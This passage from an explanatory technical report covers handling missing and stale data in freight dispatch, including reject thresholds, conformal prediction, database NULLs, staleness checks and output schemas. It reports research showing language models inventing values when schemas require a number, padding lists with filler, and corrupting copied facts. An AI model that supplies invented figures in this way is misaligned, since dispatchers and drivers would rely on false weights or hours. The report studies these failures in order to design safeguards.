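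The same method turns the truck's 47-minute-old position into an estimate with a stated error. At 80 km/h, give or take 10 km/h, the truck has travelled about 63 km, give or take 8 km. If the junction lies 20 km beyond the last reported position, a truck that kept moving has almost certainly passed it. If the junction lies 60 km beyond, the estimate can't show whether the truck has passed it. The estimate also fails if the driver stopped for lunch, so the method would need testing on real journeys, including their breaks, before use.

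### A number written by a language model

A language model will also give an error range if asked. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that this range is only more text, because the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and requested a 95% range with each estimate. The ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, but more reasoning before the answer did not consistently help. In *LLMs are Overconfident* by Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), ranges that models gave as 99% certain contained the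 true value 65% of the time.

The models' estimates were also biased on some subjects. For questions from a US health survey, their median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. The variance check in the power-grid study failed to detect this kind of error.

Hobor and colleagues largely repaired the ranges by widening them using past errors, which brought coverage close to 95% in most of their groups. The models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the newest. So a language model might one day form part of a validated estimator. To validate one, an operator would have to collect several hundred loads with known weights, have one fixed version of the model estimate each, and measure the errors. The estimator would be the whole tested procedure, separate from the model that reads the emails. For cargo weights, a table of each customer's past loads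 would probably work as well and be much easier to check.

### How certain an estimate has to be

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to answer. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* summarises his rule as refusing when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from refusing.

The rule takes a few lines to derive. Let p be the probability that the estimate leads to the right decision, e the cost of an error and r the cost of refusing, and let a right decision cost nothing. Acting then costs (1 − p) × e on average, while refusing always costs r. Acting is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

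(1 − p) × e ≤ r

and dividing by e and rearranging gives

p ≥ 1 − r/e

Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so the operator can measure them in any unit. The scoring penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for wrong answers follows from the same comparison.

Suppose that keeping the truck off the short route costs 1 unit in extra driving, and that sending it across an inadequate bridge costs 500. The threshold is 1 − 1/500, or 0.998. For a choice between two loading docks, asking might cost 2 units and a wrong guess 5, which gives a threshold of 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. An estimate with a 97% chance of being right passes one test and fails the other:

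| Decision | Cost of refusing | Cost of an error | Threshold | Average cost of acting at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route with the 40 t bridge | 1 | 500 | 0.998 | 15 |
| Choice of loading dock | 2 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

The system only has to determine whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The penalty for refusing can also vary from case to case, as it does in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For example, a late delivery does more harm when the hospital has one day of stock left than when it has ten.

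That flexibility is dangerous for legal and physical limits. If a delay cost 50 units instead of 1, the threshold for the bridge would drop to 0.9, and a truck with a 3% chance of being overweight could cross. A haulier may not exceed a bridge's weight limit to avoid a late delivery, so it should treat the cost of an error as unlimited. This raises the threshold to 1, and a truck may then cross only if its known weight, or every weight in its possible range, is within the limit. Chow's rule is better suited to decisions where an error wastes time or money.

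The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that, for example, about 99.8% of the cases assigned a probability of 99.8% turn out right. Suppose a system reports 99.9% for the short route but is right only 95% of the time. The rule approves the route, and the average loss is 25 units instead of 1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* confirms that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong. It proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case, which did better on remote-sensing images.

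High thresholds are hard to verify. Even if an estimator made no mistakes, an operator would need about 1,500 checked cases to be 95% confident that its error rate was below 0.2%. Few fleets have that many weighed loads of one type.

### Bounding the error with past cases

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past errors to calculate a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability, 1 − α. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual version. The operator collects n calibration cases, which are past cases with known answers that were not used to build the estimator, and scores each by how far the estimate was from the truth. The operator then multiplies 1 − α by n + 1, rounds up, and takes the score at that position, counting from the smallest. The range for a new case includes every value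 whose score is no larger than that one.

For example, an operator wants a 90% guarantee and has estimates for 99 past loads that a weighbridge later measured. It takes the 90th smallest of the 99 errors, say 3 t. If the estimator gives 22 t for the new load, the range is 19 t to 25 t, and the gross weight is between 33 t and 39 t. The short route now looks acceptable, but only with 90% certainty.

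A 99.8% guarantee would take at least 499 past loads, and the range would have to be as wide as the largest error among them. If a single trailer had turned out 6 t heavier than its estimate, the range would reach 28 t and rule out the short route again. (The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration cases, which is why it needs fewer than the 1,500 cases above.)

The method makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed, but it does assume exchangeability, meaning that the new case could just as well have been one of the calibration cases. A range calibrated on summer deliveries therefore carries no guarantee in the first week of snow.

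### Tests of conformal abstention

Researchers have adapted the method to decide whether a language model should answer. The system gives each answer an uncertainty score, such as one based on how low a probability the model assigned to the words in it, and withholds the answer if the score is above a cutoff set using the calibration cases.

Xu and colleagues used a score based on the model's internal activity to decide which answers to let through. On average, 75% of the answers let through were correct. This beat the methods they compared it with, but the models were small and 75% is far below 99.8%. The cutoff can only remove wrong answers that score worse than the right ones.

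An operator should ask for a limit on the error rate among submitted answers, not among all problems, because a dispatcher sees only the submitted answers. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, calibrated a small model on hard mathematics problems so that it would submit wrong answers to at most 6.5% of all problems. The share fell from 30.3% to 5.8%, but the system withheld most of its answers. The reported scores imply that it submitted right answers to only about 16.6% of the problems, so about a quarter of the answers it submitted were wrong.

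If the cutoff is outside the model, an operator can change it without retraining when the stakes change. An external cutoff doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), a method with an external cutoff had error rates 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than three methods that train the model to abstain, when all of them answered the same share of questions.

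A modest guarantee needs a manageable amount of data. *IntroConformal* (2026), a study of models that describe images, varied the number of calibration cases from 50 to 400. The systems withheld far fewer answers with 200 cases than with 100, and adding more made little difference. But the error target was 10%, much looser than a bridge would need.

Guarantees on error rates tend to fail when conditions change. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a limit of 10% errors among the answers given, and the system was supposed to stay within it in at least 95% of trials. When the mix of easy and hard questions changed, it exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Even without a change, one model exceeded it in 11% of trials, which Salem and colleagues attribute to the small calibration set.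 A storm or a new contract can change a fleet's mix of cases in the same way by bringing in more difficult ones.

Separate cutoffs for easy, medium and hard questions removed the observed violations for two of the three models, but also reduced the share of questions that one of them answered from 84.9% to 47.8%.

The guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same but the model's settings change. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads probability over possible answers, and the numerical precision with which the computer stores the model. They aimed for sets of answers that included the right one 90% of the time. The sets did so 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used in calibration, but 63.9% of the time on average, and 50.8%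 in the worst case, when the settings differed. A company that rents its model from a provider may not learn of such a change, so it should require fixed settings in its contract or recalibrate often.

Software can at least detect a severe change in the data. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calibrated models on one set of data and tested them on another. In 96% to 100% of cases, no answer met the cutoff, although this should happen in at most 10% of cases if the assumption holds. Software can count such cases without knowing the right answers and raise an alarm. Milder changes may be harder to detect.

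These experiments used examination questions, mathematics, image descriptions and security data, mostly with small models, and none used dispatch records. They support using conformal prediction, with regular recalibration, to check an estimator that works under steady conditions, but they don't justify relying on it to let a language model supply a cargo weight.

### Gaps that carry information

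Calibration cases also differ from a live data gap in that someone eventually found out the true value. Suppose drivers avoid the weighbridge when they suspect their trucks are overweight. Unweighed loads are then heavier than weighed ones, so an estimator trained only on weighed loads will give figures that are too low for the trucks that need estimates.

In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin described when an analyst may ignore the reason for a gap in the data. Roughly, this is safe if the chance of a gap depends only on what the records show. A tracker that loses its signal in a known dead zone meets this condition, because the records show that the truck was about to enter the zone. Statisticians call it informative missingness when a gap depends on an event the records leave out, such as a crash that destroys the tracker, and the analyst cannot safely ignore the reason for such a gap.

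A silent tracker is stronger evidence of an accident where trackers rarely fall silent for harmless reasons. Suppose a truck has a serious accident in one driving hour out of 10,000, and half of these accidents silence the tracker. If poor coverage silences it in one hour out of 100, about 0.5% of silent hours involve an accident, which is low but still 50 times the rate for all driving hours. On a road with excellent coverage, where harmless silence occurs in only one hour out of 10,000, about one in three silent hours involves an accident.

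The method borrowed from radar would keep moving the truck smoothly along the map in all these cases, even when the truck has crashed into a ditch. The system therefore has to check why a value is missing before an estimator fills the gap. If the silence is unusual for that place and time, the right response is to call the driver and, if there is no answer, to alert someone who can send help.

### When refusing does harm

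Refusing to estimate is often unsafe in emergency dispatch, although the procedure so far treats it as the safe outcome. If a caller collapses before giving a full address, a system that withholds the ambulance until someone confirms the address may let the patient die. Chow's rule accounts for the harm of refusing. If refusing does 400 units of harm and an error does 500, the confidence threshold for using an estimate is only 0.2. If refusing does at least as much harm as an error, any guess is at least as good as none.

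A dispatcher can act without estimating a missing figure when the action is right for every value the figure could have. If a crash has injured between one and four people, the dispatcher can send the first ambulance at once and ask how many are hurt while it is on its way, because only the second and third ambulances depend on that number. An operator can prepare for such cases by deciding in advance which part of a response never has to wait.

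When a value still has to be guessed, a low threshold means the estimate can be less accurate, but someone still has to know roughly how accurate it is. A phone network's estimate of the caller's position comes with a radius, so the dispatcher can see whether it covers one house or half a village. An address that a language model pieces together from fragments of the call comes with no indication of its accuracy. The estimate should therefore come from a named estimator or from a person who is responsible for it.

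The argument for having a person estimate is weakened by a lack of evidence. None of the studies here compares dispatchers with language models at guessing missing facts, and a tired dispatcher may well guess worse. But a dispatcher can question the caller, radio a crew that is already nearby, and withdraw the guess when something contradicts it. If a language model proved more accurate on a particular kind of gap, the operator could test it on past calls, measure its errors and use it as a named estimator for that kind of gap only. Until then, a dispatcher who estimates the weight at 24 t after counting the pallets should enter the figure as an estimate, with their name and the time.

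## Marking missing data and copying known facts by software

A system can refuse to act on a missing cargo weight only if its records show that the weight is missing. A blank field does not show this reliably, because people leave fields blank for different reasons and some programs turn a blank into a zero before anyone sees it.

### Zero, empty, unknown, not applicable, expired

Software often confuses five states of a cargo-weight field that call for different responses:

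| State | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Someone has established that the trailer is empty | Use 0 t as the weight |
| Empty | The field has no entry and no reason for the gap | Find out why |
| Unknown | Someone looked and found no weight | Ask the shipper |
| Not applicable | The truck has no trailer, so no cargo weight exists | Nothing |
| Expired | The weight was right once, but the load may have changed | Get a new figure |

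A label can also mislead if people use it loosely. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *SafeMTS Report* (2025) describes how the agency used language models to sort shipping companies' near-miss reports into fixed categories. Of the records with an entry for potential consequence, 24.6% were marked "not applicable". This label meant that the company had filled the field with text that belonged elsewhere, so the potential consequence was unknown, not that the event could have had no consequence.

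Software can keep the states apart by storing a status beside each value, along with the value's provenance (which source supplied it and when). The cargo weight of the truck in the example would have no value, the status "unknown", and the time someone last looked for it.

### How databases handle NULL

Most databases mark an absent value as NULL. The PostgreSQL database manual's *9.2. Comparison Functions and Operators* explains that NULL represents an unknown value and that an ordinary comparison with it is neither true nor false. Both 7 = NULL and NULL = NULL return NULL, the second because two unknown values may or may not be equal. To find missing values, a programmer has to use a special test, IS NULL.

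For the truck, 14 t plus NULL is NULL, and so is the result of checking whether the gross weight is at most 40 t. That result is correct, but a database search returns only the rows for which a condition is true, so a search for trucks over 40 t leaves this truck out. A dispatcher who does not find it on the list of overweight trucks may assume it is within the limit.

A rule built into the table has a different weakness. PostgreSQL accepts a row when the rule's result is true or NULL, so a rule that the gross weight must not exceed 40 t lets through a truck with no recorded cargo weight. A programmer can forbid NULL in that column, but then whoever fills in the row has to enter a number and may make one up. Allowing NULL in the table and adding IS TRUE to the bridge check is safer, because the check then returns false for a missing weight and the truck stays off the bridge.

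Totals can also hide missing data. If a truck carries three consignments of 8 t, 9 t and NULL, the database gives a total of 17 t. Yugabyte's *avg(), count(), max(), min(), sum()*, from the documentation of another database, notes that such functions silently ignore rows with a NULL. A program should therefore count the missing weights before it uses a total. If no consignments are on record, the total is NULL, but programmers can use PostgreSQL's coalesce function to replace it with zero. A truck whose paperwork has not arrived would then appear to be empty.

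The database can sometimes give a definite answer despite a gap. Crunchy Data's *9.1. Logical Operators* shows in its truth tables that "true or NULL" is true, because the unknown part cannot change the result. The earlier test of whether a gap matters uses the same reasoning. But the database does not apply this reasoning to ranges of numbers, so it gives NULL for the 44 t bridge too. Software has to store the highest possible load and check that figure instead.

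### Quality codes on industrial readings

NULL shows that a value is missing but not why, and it cannot mark a value that is present but doubtful. Industrial systems use quality codes for both purposes. OPC UA, set out in the OPC Foundation's *OPC Unified Architecture* (2026), is a common standard for exchanging data between machines and software.

Under the OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue*, a reading comes with a status code and two timestamps. The source timestamp comes from the device, and the server timestamp is when the server received the value or last knew it to be accurate. The status is Good, Uncertain or Bad, and any program that receives a reading must check the status before using the value. If the status is Bad, the server must replace the value with null. This is safer than a warning because it leaves no number for a person or a model to use by mistake.

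The OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes* lists more specific reasons. A failed sensor produces a Bad code, and a value that someone has overwritten by hand can have an Uncertain one. But a Good code does not prove that anyone measured the value. One Good code marks a value that someone entered by hand to override the normal input, and a server that does not support status information returns Good for everything.

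The codes are least helpful with old data. When a server loses contact with a device, it may keep the last good value and mark it Uncertain. The server timestamp then shows when the server last checked the connection, and there is no longer a record of when the value was last known to be true. If a truck's link failed 47 minutes ago and the server checked it 5 seconds ago, a program that uses the server timestamp will treat the truck's position as 5 seconds old.

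A program can ask the server for a value no older than a stated age. But according to the OPC Foundation's *5.11.2 Read*, a server that cannot meet the request returns its "best effort" value instead of rejecting the request. The age also depends on the server timestamp. For a truck's position, the receiving program should therefore reject anything marked Uncertain, whatever its timestamps, and check the age of Good readings itself.

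Default settings can also hide a gap. The OPC Foundation's *7.38 StatusCode* tells programs to treat a severity reserved for future use as Bad. By contrast, Cognite's *Reference*, the documentation for an industrial data platform, says that the platform treats a reading with no status code as Good. The platform also leaves Bad readings out of its replies by default, so a request for recent positions could return only the older, good ones, with no sign that the newer ones failed.

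Truck trackers mostly use other formats, so a fleet operator would have to copy the principle rather than the codes. The principle is that each reading needs a status that software can check, and that an unusable value should be removed, not just marked.

### Turning an expired position into an explicit failure

Suppose a dispatch office accepts positions up to 10 minutes old when it chooses a route. A truck at 80 km/h covers about 13 km in that time, so the limit is suitable for a junction 20 km beyond the recorded position but not for one 5 km beyond it, which the truck may already have passed. Other facts stay valid for longer, such as a truck's unladen weight, which may not change until a workshop modifies the vehicle.

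The location service returns the truck's 47-minute-old position with the status "ok". A wrapper, a small program between the service and the model, can turn this unsignalled failure into an explicit one:

```python
def current_position(truck, now, limit_min=10):
    reply = location_service(truck)
    if reply["status"] != "ok":
        return {"status": "error", "reason": "lookup failed"}
    if not reply.get("position") or not reply.get("recorded_at"):
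        return {"status": "error", "reason": "no usable value"}
    age_min = (now - reply["recorded_at"]).total_seconds() / 60
    if age_min < 0:
        return {"status": "error", "reason": "clock mismatch"}
    if age_min > limit_min:
        return {"status": "error", "reason": "expired",
                "age_min": round(age_min), "limit_min": limit_min}
    return reply
```

The wrapper first checks whether the lookup worked and whether the reply contains a position and a time. It then calculates the position's age and compares it with the limit. For this truck, the model receives the status "error", the reason "expired", an age of 47 minutes and a limit of 10. A working version would also check that the position is two plausible coordinates, since a redaction marker or corrupted text would otherwise be accepted as a position.

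The error reply leaves out the old coordinates because models often use a doubtful value despite a warning. Software can still show the old position and its age on the dispatcher's screen, or pass both to a validated estimator.

The age calculation depends on accurate clocks. *4. FUNCTIONAL REQUIREMENTS*, from a copy of the US rules for electronic logging devices, allows a device's clock to be up to 10 minutes off. The 47-minute-old position is therefore between 37 and 57 minutes old, which is too old either way. But a position that seems to be 6 minutes old could be 16 minutes old. The operator can correct for this by comparing the device's clock with its own whenever the device sends data.

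A recent timestamp can also accompany old coordinates, because a logging device that temporarily loses its position signal still records events. Another part of the same rules, *7. DATA ELEMENTS DICTIONARY*, defines a field for the distance travelled since the last valid coordinates, in whole miles. The wrapper should reject a position if that distance is too large, however recent the event.

If a moving truck's only tracker records its location once an hour, its latest position will be less than 10 minutes old only about a sixth of the time. With a strict 10-minute limit, the wrapper would reject most positions, and dispatchers would have to keep phoning drivers.

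The case for the wrapper relies on the finding that models fabricate far less when failures are signalled, but that study did not test a wrapper. A wrapper also cannot catch every bad value. If a clerk types 22 t instead of 27 t this morning, the figure is wrong even though it is recent and complete.

### Why the model should not retype known facts

A language model can change a correct value when it copies it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how real documents change when models edit them repeatedly. The study used pairs of instructions that cancel each other out. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into a file for each expense category, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A model that made no errors would return the original document.

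After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average. The average for all 19 models was about 50%. After one round trip, the same three models had lost only 3% to 6%, so a short trial would have missed most of the damage. Four models were also tested with tools for editing files and running code, and did slightly worse than without them.

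These were demanding edits to documents several pages long, and newer models may do better. Copying a weight from one field to another is also much easier. But a shipment record may pass through a model many times as the shipper, carrier and driver send changes, and one wrong digit can send a truck over a bridge that can't carry it. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse, severe and silent, which makes them hard for a dispatcher to spot. Ordinary software can copy the weight exactly every time, so there is no reason to have the model retype it.

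### Microsoft's shift-log project

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) shows how to divide the work between software and a model, field by field. The project turned operators' shift logs into structured summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. In the first version, the model received the whole log in a single prompt and had to produce the whole summary in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in every required section. An incoming crew could have seen no pending tasks in a summary because the model had left them out.

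The team then listed every output field in a spreadsheet and checked whether its value already existed in the log. More than half of the fields had values there, including timestamps, entry numbers, the severity levels that operators had assigned, and their original descriptions. Other fields needed interpretation, such as the type of an event or whether a problem was still active. The team recorded the results in a register that assigns each field to either software or the model.

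For the truck carrying medicines, a register might look like this:

| Field | Filled by | How |
|---|---|---|
| Unladen weight and trailer rating | Software | Copies them from the fleet records |
| Position and its time | Software | Calls the location service through the wrapper |
| Cargo weight | Software | Copies it from a weighbridge record, or enters "unknown" |
| Type of message | Model | Picks one label from a fixed list |
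| Order that the message concerns | Model | Picks one number from the open orders, or "none of these" |

Microsoft's new version worked in four passes. In the first, software copied all the fields assigned to it and put the events in order, without using the model. In the second, the model answered narrow questions about each log entry, such as which section it belonged in and how to classify it. Every answer had to include the entry's number.

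In the third pass, software merged the two sets of results. It built each record from the original log and added only the fields that the register assigned to the model. If the model returned a severity level that differed from the operator's, the software kept the operator's level and logged the difference. The model could not overwrite a known fact because the merge code never used the model's version. In the fourth pass, the model linked each conclusion in the finished summary to the entries that supported it and rated its confidence. Microsoft calls this the newest and least validated pass.

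The four passes raised schema compliance, the share of summaries with all the required content, from 0% to 47% (7 of 15 logs). In every log that failed, the operator had recorded no system conditions, and the software had left the corresponding sections empty. The team changed the software to write an entry stating what it had examined and that it had found nothing. Compliance rose to 73% and then to 100%, and it stayed at 100% when the team switched to a different model.

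All the logs were synthetic, and the team used the same small set to find the faults and to confirm the repairs. Compliance measures only whether the required content is present, not whether the model put an entry in the right section or classified it correctly. The last improvements came from software that wrote better entries for empty sections, so they are not evidence that the model's judgement improved.

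Those entries can also hide a mistake. If the model overlooks a follow-up task in a handover note, the software records that the model reviewed the note and identified nothing, just as it would if there had been no task. An operator may also log no conditions because nothing happened or because the shift was too busy to record them. "No entries found" is accurate in both cases, so a dispatch system should use that wording and never change it to "no problems".

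The published merge code also processes only the entries that the model has assigned to a section, so any entry the model leaves out would disappear from the summary unless another check catches it. A dispatch system can prevent this by comparing the entry numbers before and after the merge and reporting any that are missing.

### Pointing to a record and checking a quotation

A model can write a placeholder for a known fact and let software fill in the value from the source data, as in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023). A dispatch model would write "The truck weighs {{unladen_weight}} without cargo", and software would insert 14 t. If the model refers to a field that does not exist, the software prints "undefined", which a dispatcher is unlikely to mistake for a weight.

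In a test on 20 basketball reports, more than 99.5% of the placeholders pointed to the right field, even with 2023 models. An alternative method, which wrote the text first and then searched the data for each value, found the right field for only 35% to 46% of the references, because the same number can appear in several fields. In a shipment record, for example, "22" could be a weight, a number of pallets or a date.

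In a separate test with people, the links to the data cut checking time by 20% on average. The accuracy figure covers only the models' placeholders. The method also lets a model write ordinary text between placeholders, and that text can contain a made-up number. A dispatch system could guard against this by rejecting any message in which the model typed a digit itself.

Placeholders work only for data already in fields, but much of a dispatcher's information arrives in emails. For that information, the model can return the email's ID and an exact quotation, such as "18 pallets". Software checks that the quotation appears in that email and reads the number from the quotation.

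*STAGE (2026)*, a method for producing structured data from reports, uses a similar check. It converts each output value and the text of the source table to a standard form, then accepts the value if it appears in the table. The check may reject a correct value that the model has converted to another unit, such as 22,000 kg for a source entry of 22 t. Matching parts of the text can also accept a wrong value, since "22" appears in "1220". Matching a longer quotation that includes the unit makes this error less likely.

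The check in *STAGE* skips empty values and yes/no answers, because sources often do not state them literally. This omission is serious for dispatch, because if a model marks a weight as missing when the email gives it, or marks a hazardous load as not hazardous, there is no quotation to check. Searching the email for numbers followed by "t", "kg" or "tonnes" would catch some of the missed weights.

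### The wrong record and the misread message

Software can copy a value exactly from the wrong record. Suppose the hospital's supplier has two open orders this week, for 22 t and 27 t, and the driver's message mentions only "the hospital load". If the model picks the 22 t order, software copies the weight correctly and records where it came from. The gross weight comes to 36 t, so the short route looks legal. If the truck is carrying the other order, it weighs 41 t and is too heavy for the 40 t bridge. Software can reduce this risk by offering the model only the orders assigned to that truck and asking the dispatcher to choose if more than one remains.

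Free text is harder to safeguard against errors because a model can quote a message correctly but still misinterpret it. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics measured how well models could identify the causes of maritime near misses from written accounts. Maritime experts labelled a random sample of 200 of the 19,161 records from eight companies, and the team compared the models' choices with the experts' labels.

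Given only a list of permitted causes, the small model Llama 3.2 named at least one of the experts' causes in 46% to 53% of records. The team then added descriptions of the causes, combined similar ones, gave the model worked examples and switched to Maverick, a model more than 100 times larger. When Maverick was also given the events' titles and short descriptions, it named at least one of the experts' causes in 83% to 94% of records.

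This measure is generous because a record can have several causes and one match is enough. But the experts often had to infer missing context, so some mismatches may be the experts' errors. The task also takes more judgement than finding a pallet count in an email, so the figures probably overstate the error rate for simple dispatch messages.

In one of the report's examples, a label goes beyond the text. Someone moving a chair on a ship's bridge bumped a switch, and watertight doors closed on two electrical cables. The extracted causes included "Carelessness" and "Failure to Follow Procedure", but the account does not call anyone careless. It recommends adding a procedure for locking the doors, which suggests that the crew had no such procedure to follow, although it also states that crews should always remove cables when work stops.

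Before the project, about 2% of the records had a standardised cause; afterwards, 19,159 of the 19,161 did. According to the report, the models depend heavily on how much detail an account contains, and many accounts contained little. Only 14% of the records stated what might have happened if nobody had stopped the event. A nearly complete column of causes therefore does not mean that the companies reported them. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole collection, between about 1,100 and 3,300 records would have none of the causes an expert would choose.

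A researcher looking for trends across thousands of near misses can tolerate some wrong labels, but a dispatcher deciding about one truck cannot. If a driver writes "bit heavy today, taking it slow", a model may reasonably label the message as a possible weight problem. The system should store that label next to the driver's words, marked as the model's interpretation, and leave the cargo weight as "unknown". The report suggests prompting people for missing details soon after an event, while they still remember them. A dispatcher can do this immediately by asking the driver what weight the delivery note lists.

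## Output formats that force or permit a missing value

A model can report a driver's remaining hours as unknown only if its output format allows that answer. Dispatch software needs output in fixed fields, so developers give the model a schema. They can paste the schema into the prompt, which leaves the model free to write something else, or enforce it with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break it. Enforcement prevents malformed output, but if the schema requires a number, it also prevents the model from reporting that the hours are unknown.

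### How a number field turns doubt into a number

Constrained decoding adds a filter to the normal process of generating text:

1. Before the model starts, software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at each point. In a field that requires a number, the grammar allows digits but no words.
2. The model calculates a probability for every token it could write next, as it would without a schema.
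3. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks the next token.

The last three steps repeat for each token. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the rescaling as a formula. In simplified notation, the new probability of an allowed token v is

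q(v) = p(v) / Z

where p(v) is the model's own probability for v, and Z is the sum of p over all allowed tokens.

Suppose a model has to fill in the remaining hours of the driver carrying medicines, and no source gives them. In this invented case, only four answers have any probability:

| Answer | Model's own probability | After a required number field |
|---|---|---|
| unknown | 0.70 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
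| 8 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The three numbers together have a probability of 0.30, so when the format excludes "unknown", the probability of "6" rises from 0.12 to 0.12 / 0.30, or 0.40. If the software always picks the most likely token, it writes 6, and the output doesn't show that the model gave "unknown" a probability of 0.70. If the long route takes five hours, a route planner will accept it, although the driver may have only four hours left, or none.

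Adding "unknown" to the permitted answers solves the problem in this example, because the software then removes nothing and "unknown" stays the most likely answer. This works only if the model already gives "unknown" a high probability, and experiments show that many models don't.

### Required fields with nothing to put in them

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave thirteen models questions that nobody could answer from the input. One set contained 40 social-media posts with like and reply counts but no reply text, and the model had to describe how people had reacted. Each model answered in free text, in a schema that permitted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field, and in a schema that required a concrete answer. The schemas were part of the prompt, so a model could still refuse to follow them.

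Nine of the models were open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run them. The table gives the share of answers with invented content:

| Model | Free text | "Insufficient evidence" permitted | Concrete answer required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B (open) | 88% | 60% | 100% |
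| Gemma 4 E4B (open) | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case. In free text, it almost always said there was no reply data. When the schema required a sentiment, it reported one in all 40 trials, along with themes the replies supposedly contained.

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. The evidence is strong for GPT-5.5, because only the format changed. It is much weaker for most of the open-weight models, which had already invented reactions in at least 82% of their free-text answers and did slightly worse with the required fields.

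Haiku invented nothing under the required schema because it broke the format every time and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials. A program that expects structured data treats such a reply as a crash, which the paper counts as a drawback of honesty. In dispatch, the crash is useful because it signals a failure that software can pass to a dispatcher, whereas an invented number goes straight into the route plan.

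A second set of 20 items used support tickets for phone calls that had no transcript. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's sentiment from a fixed list, list the complaints, and give a representative quotation. It invented the sentiment in all 20 trials, for example "frustrated" for a ticket with high priority and three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in 3 trials. It never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. A fixed list has no room for a disclaimer unless it includes an option for missing data. A number field has no room for one either, though the study didn't test this.

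When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so their refusals in the other trials did not come from a general tendency to refuse.

A required field can also make an instruction in the prompt ineffective. In an earlier version of the task with free-text answers, an instruction not to infer sentiment cut invented answers from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5, and stopped invented answers completely in one, Phi-4. Each model had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a dispatch office that has tested "never guess a weight" in a chat window should test it again after adding a schema.

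Usman then enforced the schemas through constrained decoding, which makes a refusal in prose impossible. Five open-weight models invented content in 98% to 100% of trials when the schema had no option to mark a value as missing, and in 100% when it had one. In 203 trials, they used that option 12 times for the level of controversy and never for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction. The paper interprets this as models avoiding the option wherever using it would mean not giving an answer, but it did not test that explanation against others, such as the order of the fields.

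The enforced runs left out GPT-5.5 and the Claude models. All items were synthetic and in English, and most concerned impressions of people's mood. A missing cargo weight is a different kind of gap, so models may handle it better or worse.

### Minimum list lengths

A schema can also require a list to have a minimum number of entries. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) tested what happens when a document contains fewer. In one example, an email made a single request, but the schema required at least three. The model returned the request, a sentence of background, and "Thanks, Alan" as the three requests.

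They ran eight open-weight models on 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and meeting records, and compared the length of each list with a checked count of the true items. The middle column below covers documents with fewer true items than the minimum, which was 3 or 5. The last column covers 105 documents with no true items and a minimum of 1.

| Condition | Lists with too many entries | Empty documents that produced an entry |
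|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| Minimum stated in the prompt | 55.4% | 42.3% |
| Same, plus a line that fewer items are fine | 31.0% | 31.8% |
| Minimum enforced by the decoder | 90.1% | 82.4% |
| Same, with "N/A" permitted | 51.0% | 30.0% |

The decoder largely explains the enforced figures because it prevents the list from ending early, so the model has to write something. The increase under a minimum that appears only in the prompt is more informative, because the models could have stopped early but most treated the number as a target.

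Most of the extra entries were real text from the document. About half would pass the quotation check described earlier, which confirms that each entry occurs in the source. For example, if a haulier's schema requires at least two stops for each order and an email names only one delivery address, the model may take the second from the sender's signature. That address is genuine and matches the email, so it passes the check, and the truck makes an unnecessary stop at the customer's head office.

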